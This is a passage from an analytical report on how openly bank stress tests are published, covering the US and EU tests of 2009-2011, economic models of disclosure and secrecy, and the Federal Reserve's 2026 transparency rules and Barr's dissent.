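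To test this explanation, the researchers estimated the shortfall investors had expected at each bank from its abnormal return in late February, when the government published its terms and Bernanke made his remark about nationalisation. That news should have mattered only to banks that investors expected to fall short. The size of a bank's announced shortfall alone explained almost none of the share-price reaction to the results. Once the researchers allowed for the expected shortfall, a larger announced shortfall went with a lower return, and the model explained more than 60% of the variation. They concluded that investors had known which banks were weak but not how weak they were.

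This conclusion depends heavily on the February measure and is based on only 18 banks. The researchers also estimated normal share-price behaviour from July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis. By 2009, weak banks' shares had become much more volatile, so their returns may have looked abnormally high on any day with good news. That would make February and May returns move together even if neither measured expectations. The January fall in weak banks' shares doesn't depend on this method, so the finding that investors already knew which banks were weak is more secure than the finding about the size of the gaps.

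Flannery and colleagues studied nine announcements of American test results between 2009 and 2015. They argue that averaging returns across banks can hide information, because if one bank's shares rise 3% on its result and another's fall 3%, the average is zero even though investors learned something about both. So they measured the size of each abnormal return and ignored its sign. The size averaged 2.75% over three days at tested banks and was significantly larger than usual on seven of the nine dates. Reactions were larger at riskier banks and at those with more debt.

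The 2009 result is less clear than its reputation suggests. Share prices had swung so widely in the preceding months that several measures showed no significant effect in May, and the researchers also had to compare the announcement with the calmer months afterwards. But the price of insuring banks' debt against default moved significantly only in 2009, as one would expect if default seemed a real possibility only then. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks*, which covers a longer period, finds that rating agencies disagreed less about American banks after test results came out.

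### Europe's tests of 2010 and 2011

Europe published its results on 23 July 2010. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) had tested 91 banks from 20 countries, and its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven fell below the pass mark: five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and Agricultural Bank of Greece. A year later the European Banking Authority (EBA), a new EU agency, ran a second test with a stricter definition of capital. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) gave results for 90 banks, eight of which failed.

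| | US, May 2009 | Europe, July 2010 | Europe, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Pass mark, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 6% Tier 1 and 4% common | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core Tier 1 |
| Growth in the bad scenario | -3.3%, then zero | Zero, then -0.4% | 4 percentage points below forecast |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 | 20 on end-2010 accounts, 8 after new capital |
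| Total shortfall | $185bn, or $74.6bn after later changes | €3.5bn | €26.8bn, or €2.5bn after new capital |
| Source | Federal Reserve; Peristiani and colleagues | CEBS | EBA |

The bad scenario in the 2010 European test looks mild beside the American one. The EU economy had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009, yet the scenario assumed no growth in 2010 and a 0.4% contraction in 2011. It assumed European banks would lose 4.4% of their corporate loans and 2.1% of their retail loans over two years, compared with 9.1% of all loans in the American test. Part of the difference is reasonable, since European banks had already recorded very large losses in 2009 and the two groups held different loans. But the total shortfall of €3.5 billion was tiny for banks holding about two-thirds of the EU's banking assets, and their capital included €170 billion from governments.

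The larger omission was a default by a euro-area government, which investors feared at the time. The test reduced the value of government bonds only in the banks' trading books, which held assets for short-term buying and selling. *EU bank stress tests* (2010), a review by the BIS, the bank for central banks, pointed out that banks held the vast bulk of those bonds elsewhere. CEBS also did not directly test liquidity, a bank's ability to keep borrowing enough to pay its debts as they came due.

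Markets still reacted favourably at first. European banks' shares rose by 2% on the next trading day, and the largest banks reportedly found it easier to borrow. BIS attributes some of this reaction to the consistent figures on each bank's holdings of government bonds. This seems plausible, because an investor who distrusted the official scenario could use them to work out the effect of a government default.

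#### The Irish banks that passed

The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* reported that Bank of Ireland passed with a ratio of 7.1% and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) with 6.5%, against a pass mark of 6%. AIB welcomed the result the same day in its *CEBS Stress Test* (2010). By late November both banks were waiting for a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

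Funding problems alone do not explain this. ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks* reports that both banks revealed large capital shortfalls about three months after passing. In March 2011, a much stricter Irish test found that the country's banks needed €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall that CEBS had found in all of Europe eight months earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because property losses had continued in the meantime and the Irish test aimed for more safety. But the gap is too large for the 2010 result to have been a good guide to the banks' losses.

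The 2011 European test did detect the problem in Ireland. Based on their accounts for the end of 2010, the three Irish banks would have had an average capital ratio of -0.1% in the bad scenario, and all three would have failed. Once the EBA counted the capital they had received or arranged by the end of April 2011, the average rose to 9.8% and all three passed.

#### Dexia's pass in 2011

The EBA had told banks that capital they raised by the end of April would count in the test. They raised about €50 billion, and the EBA said when it presented the results that they had acted early "to ensure they passed the test". The number of failures fell from 20 to eight. Much of the effect came before the results were published, as with the carmakers that redesigned their cars before IIHS published its first ratings. The €50 billion overstates the test's effect, however, because some of the money came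 from governments and from restructuring plans that authorities had already approved.

Dexia, a French and Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, was among the strongest performers. Its core Tier 1 ratio would have fallen from 12.1% to 10.4% under stress, and FIRSTonline counted eight banks with a higher stressed ratio. In October, three months after the results, Belgium bought the bank's Belgian arm for €4 billion. Mail & Guardian's *And the first bailout goes to … Dexia* (2011) reported that Belgium, France and Luxembourg also guaranteed €90 billion of its funding.

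FIRSTonline blamed the scenario, which still included no default in the euro area. The EBA had openly said that its scenario was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent one. This badly restricted the test, because supervisors could not examine the event investors feared most without contradicting their own governments.

Adding a Greek default would probably not have been enough to fail Dexia, though. Dexia (2011) reported €17.0 billion of core capital and €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010. Its exposure to Greece was about €3.4 billion. If it had lost all of that, its ratio would have fallen by

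$$\frac{3.4}{140.8} \approx 2.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Subtracting this from the stressed ratio of 10.4% leaves about 8%, well above the pass mark of 5%. This calculation ignores possible losses on other governments' bonds, which might have been much larger. But the immediate cause of the rescue was that other banks no longer wanted to lend Dexia enough to keep operating. A capital test can't detect that directly, however severe a recession it assumes.

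Supervisors therefore needed better estimates of the Irish banks' losses, which a harsher scenario and stricter checks could provide. But for Dexia, they needed a second test of whether the bank could survive if lenders stopped funding it.

In 2009, opponents of publication feared that lenders would flee a bank that regulators named as weak, but the banks in these two cases (AIB, Bank of Ireland and Dexia) had all passed. This does not prove that naming weak banks is safe, because most of the named banks were small and authorities were already working with those that failed the 2010 test. But an undeserved good score can also do harm, which a publisher will miss if it considers only the harm from a bad one.

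### What disclosure can cost even when the test is right

Goldstein and Sapra's 2012 draft describes three drawbacks of publishing accurate test results, and the version they published in 2014 adds a fourth. Two of the four are common problems with ratings. Banks may choose assets that look good in the test, which is one argument for keeping the supervisors' models secret, and creditors may overreact to a public result because they expect others to react.

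Publishing test results may also lead analysts and traders to stop doing their own research. Studying a bank is expensive, and it pays only if the analyst learns something that others don't know. If the regulator is about to publish a good estimate, fewer people will bother. Share prices then contain less independent information, and supervisors lose a useful check on their own judgement.

The fourth drawback is that test results can prevent banks from insuring each other. Banks can share risks by lending to each other, provided that none of them knows who will need help. Suppose that two banks each face an even chance of a €10 billion loss, and that exactly one of them will suffer it. Before they know which, both would gladly agree to split the loss. If an accurate test first reveals which bank it will be, the other has no reason to agree.

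Flannery and colleagues found very little evidence of these costs in the American tests. After disclosure began, more analysts followed the tested banks, and their forecasts did not become less accurate. Banks did not noticeably shift their lending towards types of loan that did well in the test, and they did not reduce their lending to and borrowing from each other.

This is reassuring about publishing results every year in quiet times, but less so about publishing them in a crisis. Apart from 2009, the period was fairly calm, and few banks failed. The researchers also had only totals for each type of loan, so they couldn't tell whether a bank was choosing different borrowers within a type. Two of them worked for the Federal Reserve, which runs the tests.

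They did not test a further concern raised by Mitchell Berlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Examiners depend on bank staff to show them problems that are hard to find from outside, and staff who expect those problems to be made public have a reason to say less. The American test of 2009 used extremely detailed confidential data from each bank, so it could have become less accurate if staff had been less candid. The danger is probably greater when results are published routinely than in a single emergency, because bankers can plan for routine publication.

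### Giving strong and weak banks the same grade

A regulator can avoid some of the harm from naming weak banks by publishing less detail. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Goldstein and Leitner show that a regulator's best policy can be to disclose nothing in good times and only coarse grades in bad ones.

Ten banks each need funding of 1. Investors know how many are strong and how many are weak, but not which are which. They will fund any group of banks they can't tell apart if the banks' average value is at least 1.

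Suppose first that six banks are worth 1.2 and four are worth 0.8. If the regulator says nothing, the average is

$$\frac{6 \times 1.2 + 4 \times 0.8}{10} = 1.04$$

and investors fund all ten. If the regulator names the weak banks, investors fund only the six strong ones. Here disclosure costs four banks their funding.

Now suppose that four banks are worth 1.2 and six are worth 0.8. The average is 0.96, so with silence investors fund none. Full disclosure is better than silence, because it rescues the four strong banks. But the regulator can do better still by giving the same "pass" to the four strong banks and four of the weak ones. The average value of a bank with a pass is then

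$$\frac{4 \times 1.2 + 4 \times 0.8}{8} = 1$$

and investors fund eight. They are not deceived, because they know that half of the banks with a pass are weak.

| | Six strong, four weak | Four strong, six weak |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 funded | 0 funded |
| Name every bank's value | 6 funded | 4 funded |
| One pass grade for strong banks and some weak ones | 10 funded | 8 funded |

The weaker the weak banks are, the fewer of them can share the grade with strong banks. If strong banks are worth $1+a$ and weak ones $1-b$, then at most $s \times a/b$ weak banks can share the grade with $s$ strong ones. If weak banks were worth 0.6 instead of 0.8, only two could share it with four strong banks, and investors would fund six banks in total.

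In practice, the arrangement leaves no margin for error. If investors suspect that the regulator has passed a fifth weak bank, the average falls to 0.98 and all nine banks lose their funding, including the four strong ones. The European test of 2010 came close to this problem. It passed 84 of 91 banks, and after Irish banks that had passed needed rescuing, investors had good reason to ask how many of the others deserved to pass.

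Strong banks also have a reason to leave the group. Investors who fund the whole group will charge each member for average risk, so a strong bank that could prove its value would get better terms. As more strong banks left, the remaining group would become too weak to fund. To prevent this, the regulator would have to stop banks from publishing their own results, or at least make such claims hard to verify. It would also have to give identical banks different grades, since two of the six weak banks fail and four pass.

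Finally, the example treats funding as many banks as possible as the goal. Each weak bank returns only 0.8 for every 1 invested, so funding it makes sense only if its collapse would cost other people more than the 0.2 it wastes. That can easily be true of a large bank in a panic, because its failure can bring down others. It is less obvious for other products. If some readers want to exploit the weakest product, as attackers on AI models do, they could still use the names of the two that failed.

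### Whether the backstop made the difference

A common explanation for the contrast between the American test of 2009 and the European tests is that the American test was credible and came with a backstop, and that openness alone would not have worked. The best evidence for the backstop is that shares in the weak banks jumped in late February 2009, when the government explained what it would do with such banks but before anyone outside the government had seen a result. The cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other tested banks. Peristiani and colleagues infer that bondholders were relieved that the government would not nationalise weak banks on the basis of the test.

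The reassurance went beyond the promise of capital. In the same hearing, Bernanke agreed "absolutely" that some banks were too big to fail. About a week later, shares in the next 50 largest banks, which were not tested, started to fall behind those of the 19 tested banks. The 50 could apply to the Treasury's programme on the same terms, so access to capital can't explain the difference. Investors may have concluded that the government would protect the 19 from failure but not the others. However, the smaller banks' commercial property loans were also deteriorating, which could explain at least some of the gap.

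Europe had backstops too, but they were uneven. In 2010 some countries had arranged facilities before the results came out, and others announced that government money was available if needed. Governments could easily afford to cover the reported shortfall of €3.5 billion, but that figure was far too low, and promising to cover it did little to settle who would cover the real losses. The test had to be credible before a backstop could reassure anyone, because a promise to repair the weaknesses a test finds doesn't reassure people who believe it missed most of them.

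The American test had other advantages. It did not simulate a run either, but the Federal Reserve was already lending to banks and the government was guaranteeing much of their short-term debt. One national government backed all 19 banks, whereas CEBS left the repair of weak banks to national authorities. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, said in May 2009 that fears of a deeper recession had eased and markets had improved. The European tests took place while the government debt crisis there was getting worse. American supervisors also saw their results before releasing them, and the results were bearable. One American test and two European ones during the crisis are too few to separate all of these causes. The February share prices make it likely that the backstop mattered, but they cannot show that publication would have failed without it.

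In *Runs versus Lemons* (2017), Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon explain why a government's ability to pay should affect how much it discloses about banks. If it reveals too little, investors can't tell good banks from bad ones, and good banks may stop raising money because investors offer too low a price. But revealing too much makes creditors run from the weak banks. A government that can credibly protect those creditors has less to fear from a run, so it can reveal more.

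In the ten-bank example with four strong banks and six weak ones, a government with no money can get eight banks funded by using the shared pass grade. If it has 0.4 to spend, it can also add 0.2 to the value of each of the two banks that fail, and investors will fund all ten. With 1.2, it can instead name all six weak banks and raise the value of each to 1. Investors then fund all ten without having to trust that the regulator has mixed strong and weak banks in the right proportions, and strong banks can borrow on terms that reflect their own value.

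In 2009 the United States came close to having a fully credible backstop for its banks, whereas the Irish government had promised to support its banks and then needed a rescue itself. A large backstop can cost less than a small one, since creditors who believe in it have no reason to run. The American programme seems to fit this pattern, because only one bank drew on it. But the promise looked cheap partly because the Treasury had already put $216 billion into preferred shares of the 19 banks by the time of the test.

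## Deciding how much of the test to reveal beforehand

A regulator that has decided to name banks when it publishes results must also decide how much to tell them about the test beforehand. For years the US Federal Reserve published each bank's results but withheld the full models that produced them. In September 2026, after banks had sued, it committed to a much more open policy. Its former head of bank supervision dissented.

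### Four things a tester can publish

Publishing results doesn't require publishing the test, and a tester can open some parts of the test while keeping others closed.

| Part | In a crash test | In a bank stress test | What a maker could do with it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Each car's grade | Each bank's projected losses and capital | Work out from past results what the test rewards |
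| Scenario | A 40 mph crash into a barrier that covers a quarter of the front | A deep recession with falling house prices | Prepare for that kind of event |
| Scoring model | The rules that turn intrusion and dummy readings into a grade | The equations that turn a recession and a bank's loans into losses | Take risks that the model underrates |
| Exact test items | Which side of the car and which body style | The figure for each economic variable in each quarter, and the date of the balance sheet | Improve only what the tester will look at |

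The one-sided SUVs are an example of the last row. Makers knew that IIHS would crash the driver's side, and some strengthened only that side.

The timing of disclosure matters as well as the content. The Federal Reserve has usually applied its hypothetical recession to banks' balance sheets as of 31 December and released the final scenario by 15 February. Banks therefore saw the scenario's exact figures before the results, but too late to change the loans that the test would cover.

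### Why the Federal Reserve withheld its models

The Federal Reserve disclosed its stress test in stages. In 2011 it published the scenario but no bank's results, and from 2012 it published both. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of research by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, explains that until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its models only in broad terms. In *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), the Federal Reserve began to release some equations and key variables and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. It still did not release the models in full.

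Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, gave the main reason against full disclosure in 2016, when he warned that it "would permit firms to game the system". Suppose a model projects that two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in a recession, but a bank that has seen the model knows that the second kind, which pays more interest, would lose 8%. If the bank moves $100 billion from the first kind to the second, it earns more and its projected loss stays at $5 billion, but its real expected loss rises to $8 billion.

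If every bank can see the same mistake in the model, they may all buy the same loans. A recession that hits those loans would hurt all the banks at once. Leitner and Williams point out that the hypothetical portfolios could also have this effect, because a bank can hold something close to a published portfolio and be fairly sure how the regulator will score it.

Outside experts also defended secrecy. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* argued in 2016 that more openness would make the tests much less effective. In *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, Guynn discusses papers by three academics who all seemed to oppose any further disclosure of models or scenarios.

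### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly. Leitner and Williams (2017), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, took this complaint seriously and built a model of when it should change the regulator's policy. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a pass mark and commits to revealing its estimate of a risky portfolio's value or keeping it secret.
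2. The bank learns $\omega$, what the risky portfolio would really be worth in a crisis. The regulator gets only a noisy estimate of it.
3. The regulator shows the bank this estimate if it has committed to do so.
4. The bank chooses the risky portfolio or a safe one that always passes.
5. The regulator passes the risky portfolio if its estimate reaches the pass mark. Otherwise it makes the bank switch to the safe one, which costs the bank $c$.

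If a risky portfolio passes, the bank gains $u(\omega)$, which is always positive. Society gains $v(\omega)$, which is negative if the portfolio is worth too little in a crisis. The safe portfolio gives both zero.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank takes the risky portfolio whenever the estimate is high enough to pass. It does so even when it knows that the estimate is wrong and the portfolio is bad for society. Under secrecy, the bank has to weigh the chance of failing, $F(\omega)$, which is lower for better portfolios. It takes the risk only if

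$$[1-F(\omega)]\,u(\omega) \ge F(\omega)\,c$$

Keeping the test secret therefore makes use of what a bank knows about its own portfolio, because a bank with a bad portfolio expects to fail and stays away. But if the consequences of failing are severe, a bank with a good portfolio stays away too.

The functions from Leitner and Williams's numerical example show how large each effect can be. Every value of $\omega$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, $u = \omega + 0.5$ and $v = \omega - 0.5$, so society wants the risky portfolio only if $\omega$ is above 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.5, the chance of failing is $0.75 - 0.5\omega$. The condition above then gives these results:

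| Bank's cost of failing, $c$ | Lowest $\omega$ at which it takes the risk under secrecy | Society's expected gain under secrecy | Society's expected gain if the regulator reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.067 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.013 | 0.042 |

Keeping the test secret makes the bank do exactly what society wants when the cost is 1, but when the cost is 4, secrecy makes the bank give up nearly every good portfolio, and revealing the test is better. The two policies are equally good at a cost of about 2.9, roughly three times what the bank would gain from an average risky portfolio.

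A regulator that can choose the pass mark can also reassure a cautious bank by making the secret test easier. For the bank with a cost of 4, lowering the pass mark to 0.2 brings its threshold back to 0.50 and raises society's expected gain to 0.113, close to the 0.125 that a regulator with perfect information could achieve. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator knows the bank's cost of failing, and failing costs nobody else anything, secrecy with a well-chosen pass mark is always at least as good as revealing the test.

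This no longer holds when banks differ a lot and must all meet the same pass mark. A mark low enough to reassure the most cautious bank gives the most reckless one too much freedom. In the example, though, the differences have to be enormous before revealing the test is better. The median cost there is 2, and secrecy is still better when the middle two thirds of banks have costs ranging from about 0.3 to 15. So the paper gives a fair amount of support to the Federal Reserve's old policy if the regulator can adjust the pass mark, even though it is best known for showing that secrecy can be a mistake. Often the regulator can't adjust it, because the law or an earlier rule may fix the minimum.

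Failing a bank on the test can also hurt other people, for instance by delaying useful loans. It can then be better to reveal the test to very reckless banks as well as very cautious ones. Secrecy hardly deters a reckless bank, so it mostly leads to failed tests that revealing the test would have avoided.

The later version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), finds that some disclosure can be best even when the regulator can make the test easier. For example, the regulator could promise to tell the bank whenever the regulator's model values an asset especially highly. A bank that hears nothing infers that the estimate is lower and doesn't buy. The drawback is that a bank told of a high estimate may buy the asset even if it knows the asset is worth less. Partial disclosure with a hard test suits banks that don't much mind failing, while an easy test with no disclosure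 works better for banks that fear failure.

The model covers one bank taking one test. Real banks take the test every year, so they can learn about a secret scoring model from their scores.

### How much the published results gave away

By 2014 the results of the Federal Reserve's stress tests had become easy to predict. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the published results from 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014 for the 18 bank holding companies that took part in all four years. Across these companies, the losses projected in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those projected in 2014.

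That correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because it uses losses in dollars. In 2014 banks' losses ranged from $0.5 billion to $55.5 billion, and a bank with a huge loan book will have large losses in any recession. Glasserman and Tangirala list other explanations that don't involve gaming. If a bank's loans and the Federal Reserve's scenarios stay similar from year to year, the results should too, and the models should change less as the staff refine them. But banks also have a reason to avoid assets that the test penalises and to match their own risk estimates to the regulator's. The published results don't show which of these causes is responsible, so they are weak evidence of gaming.

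Glasserman and Tangirala also compared two recession scenarios from 2014, using loss rates to remove the effect of size. The Federal Reserve had published results for 30 companies under an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so one could have hurt credit cards more and the other mortgages more. For each company, Glasserman and Tangirala regressed the severe loss rates on the milder ones across up to seven types of loan. The milder loss rates explained 96% of the variation on average. Bank of America's loss rates were a little over 25% higher in the severe scenario across all seven types.

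Some of this fit comes from differences between types of loan. Credit cards lost 15.6% on average in the severe scenario and first mortgages 4.6%, and cards would probably do worse in almost any recession. But Glasserman and Tangirala found the same straight-line pattern when they compared companies within each type of loan. The second scenario was mostly a scaled version of the first, so readers learned little more from it about which banks were vulnerable to which risks.

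They also found no significant link between the size of a bank's projected losses and how its shares moved relative to the market on the announcement. Flannery and colleagues had found unusually large share-price movements around most announcements. Both findings can be right because, for several years, the Federal Reserve also announced whether it objected to a bank's plans to pay its shareholders, and investors may have found those decisions harder to predict than the losses.

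#### Hedges that worked only in the test

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and former vice chair for supervision, describes a clearer case of gaming in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In the late 2010s, he says, some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

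Suppose a bank pays $20 million for a three-month contract that pays out $2 billion if share prices halve. Its projected loss in the stress test falls by nearly $2 billion. But the contract gives the bank very little protection against a real recession, because a recession usually lasts longer than three months and nobody will sell the next contract for $20 million once it starts.

Barr doesn't name the banks or give exact figures, and he told the story while arguing against disclosure. His example also shows the limits of secrecy, because the banks used these hedges while the full models were still unpublished. They only needed to know that the scenario would be a deep recession, which was easy to guess from the Federal Reserve's published rules for designing scenarios. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining the banks.

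#### The date of the balance sheet

A bank can also make its balance sheet look safer on the date the test uses, a practice bankers call window dressing. It might sell risky assets in December and buy them back in January, or postpone a payment to shareholders. A fixed, public date makes this possible even if banks don't know the model or the scenario.

An outsider can look for window dressing by comparing capital in the quarter of the test with the quarters before and after, both at tested banks and at similar banks that don't take the test. A rise in both groups would suggest an ordinary end-of-year pattern. If capital rises only at the tested banks and then falls back, window dressing is the most likely explanation, but this is not conclusive, because the tested banks are the largest ones and may have their own seasonal business. A tester could make the comparison much more informative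 by moving the test date, since only window dressing should move with it.

### The lawsuit and the new rules

By 2016, critics were arguing that the Federal Reserve was breaking the law on how agencies make rules, because its stress test had binding consequences and the public had not been able to comment on it first. The consequences became more direct in 2020, when the Federal Reserve introduced the stress capital buffer, which is extra capital that each bank must hold. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio in the test plus a year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a model overestimated a bank's losses by one percentage point, the bank could therefore have to hold one percentage point more capital.

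In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would change its stress test, and trade associations for the large banks sued it the same month to make it publish drafts of the models and scenarios for comment. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comment on the models, its rules for designing scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios. The documents covered equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

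The proposed calendar preserved some of the old protection, because banks would still see the scenarios only after the date of the balance sheets being tested. The Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October and final ones by 15 February, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency* reports that the Fed would also move the balance sheet date from 31 December to 30 September.

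The first draft scenarios came out in October 2025, before the usual December date, so banks had time to adjust to them. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, acknowledged the risk that banks would do so. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep existing capital buffers until 2027, which removed most of the reward for adjusting.

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any year since the 2020 reform. This is poor evidence that the new openness caused the smaller fall. The banks had little to gain from gaming a test that would not change their buffers. The scenario was also milder in some respects, with a smaller rise in unemployment and a somewhat smaller fall in house prices, and the banks may have been stronger.

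The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. The rules largely follow the proposals, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Every year the public can comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve chose that year so that both results would come from models the public had commented on.

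The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total. Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. If $x_t$ is a bank's result in year $t$, the averaged result changes from one year to the next by

$$\frac{x_t+x_{t-1}}{2}-\frac{x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}}{2}=\frac{x_t-x_{t-2}}{2}$$

If a bank's results vary randomly around a stable level, averaging them over two years typically halves the change from one year to the next. But when the risk really does change, the average takes an extra year to reflect it fully. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its averaged result is 4% in the first year and 5% only in the second.

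### Bowman's case and Barr's

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, bases her case for openness partly on fairness. She was disappointed that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". She also argues that openness makes the test more accurate. In February 2026 she said that waiting for public feedback before setting new buffers would let the Federal Reserve correct any deficiencies in its models, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). In a statement carried by the ABA Banking Journal, she supported averaging so that banks' requirements would swing less from year to year.

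The point about fairness seems strong to me as a matter of principle, but a report should weigh it by its consequences.

Once a test sets a legal requirement, an error in its model can cost a bank billions of dollars in capital, and the bank can't challenge an equation it has never seen. The claim that disclosure makes the test more accurate depends on who comments. The Federal Reserve received five comments on the 2026 scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

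In his October 2025 dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that the comments will act as a "one-way ratchet", because banks will object wherever a model overestimates their losses and keep quiet wherever it underestimates them. This problem remains even if the scenario is published after the date of the balance sheets. A bank with a lot of commercial property can no longer sell it in time, but it can argue that the scenario's fall in property prices is too severe.

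Barr also expects banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate and to spend less on their own risk management. Having to ask for comment on each material change would slow updates to the models as new risks appear. As a precedent, he cites the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. He says the test became formulaic before the financial crisis and missed the companies' growing risks.

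Barr's largest estimate is that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, worth about $115 billion. But this is an objection to more lenient models, which the Federal Reserve could have adopted without disclosing them. The Federal Reserve said that changes to its revenue model would largely offset the effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies partly on the banks' own estimates. When the Federal Reserve adopted the final rules, it asked for further comment on how to model one part of that revenue, income other than interest.

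Barr (2026) saw the freeze on buffers as the first sign of stagnation, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the Federal Reserve was keeping them at "outdated levels" when it could have based them on the banks' current risks. One pause during a change of system is weak evidence of lasting stagnation, but it shows that consultation can delay the use of new results.

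Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The comparison fits the models better than the scenarios. Under the proposed calendar, a bank would see the scenario only after it had in effect handed in its answers, while a published model would remain useful for later years' tests. Barr's most persuasive point is probably that the Federal Reserve can't take back a model once it is published. His dissent also notes that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate how much this would lower capital. Nobody can measure that from experience yet either, because the new buffers have not taken effect.

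Barr would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. Ordinary regulation would set the buffers high enough to keep total capital the same, and supervisors could then vary the test freely while still publishing each bank's results. But requirements would fit each bank's own risks less closely. His proposal addresses a conflict over disclosure. The more a firm stands to lose from a score, the stronger its claim to see how the tester calculated it, and the more it gains by exploiting what it sees.

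### Which parts any tester can open

Before revealing part of a test, the tester can ask how the easiest way to raise the score on that part would affect the real risk. If the easiest way is to make the product safer, disclosure does little harm and helps makers improve. A carmaker that knows how far the cabin may deform still has to build a stronger cabin to score well, at least on the side that the tester hits. But a bank that knows a loss model's equations can raise its score by buying assets whose risk the model underestimates. Disclosure is most dangerous when the maker understands the product better than the tester does and can easily change it.

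Testers can usually reveal the general kind of scenario beforehand, because makers can't prepare for a hazard that nobody has described. They can publish the exact version once the product is fixed, as the Federal Reserve does with its scenarios. This works only if the product stays fixed until the test is over and the next test differs enough from the published one.

Using several scenarios and counting the worst result makes advance knowledge of the scenarios less valuable. Hedging against one market shock doesn't help a bank if another shock then causes the larger loss. But the scenarios must differ in kind, and the two recession scenarios of 2014 hardly did.

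The tester should keep exact test items secret for as long as it plans to reuse them. Once it retires them, it can publish them so that readers can judge whether they were fair. Scoring rules can be partly disclosed from the start. A tester that is unsure how much to reveal can explain what the rules penalise and roughly how heavily, then release more if makers turn out to be avoiding good designs for fear of the test. Starting with less is safer because the tester cannot make details secret again after publishing them.

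#### Checking what stays closed

When a test is closed, readers have to trust the tester, so someone outside should be able to check the test. For example, the tester could run sample products through the scoring model and publish the scores, as the Federal Reserve did with its hypothetical portfolios. This shows how the model behaves without revealing its equations. An independent reviewer could choose new samples each year and publish them afterwards, to keep makers from using them as a template.

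Goldstein and Sapra propose publishing each bank's exposures by type of asset, country and maturity, Chicago Booth Review reports, so that an analyst can apply separate loss estimates and see whether the official result looks too good. If a bank had moved $100 billion into the loans whose risk the test underrated in the earlier example, the official loss would still be $5 billion, but an analyst who expected those loans to lose 8% would get $8 billion. The published exposures have to be detailed enough to show the move, and that detail also makes them commercially sensitive.

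Independent estimates can serve the same purpose. American banks have had to publish their own projected losses under the Federal Reserve's scenarios, and several groups of researchers have built stress tests from public data. A reviewer can look for errors where two estimates differ widely, though the gap doesn't show which one is wrong.

Some questions require access to the closed material. A reviewer bound by confidentiality can rerun the scoring on a few products, check that every maker faced the same test, and look for errors that favour one of them. Before testing begins, the tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items and scoring code, a short string that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. The reviewer can then confirm that the tester did not adjust the test after seeing the results. The reviewer also has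 to judge whether the test was good, which the fingerprint cannot show, and should therefore be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion without the tester's permission.

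## The scores now published for AI safeguards

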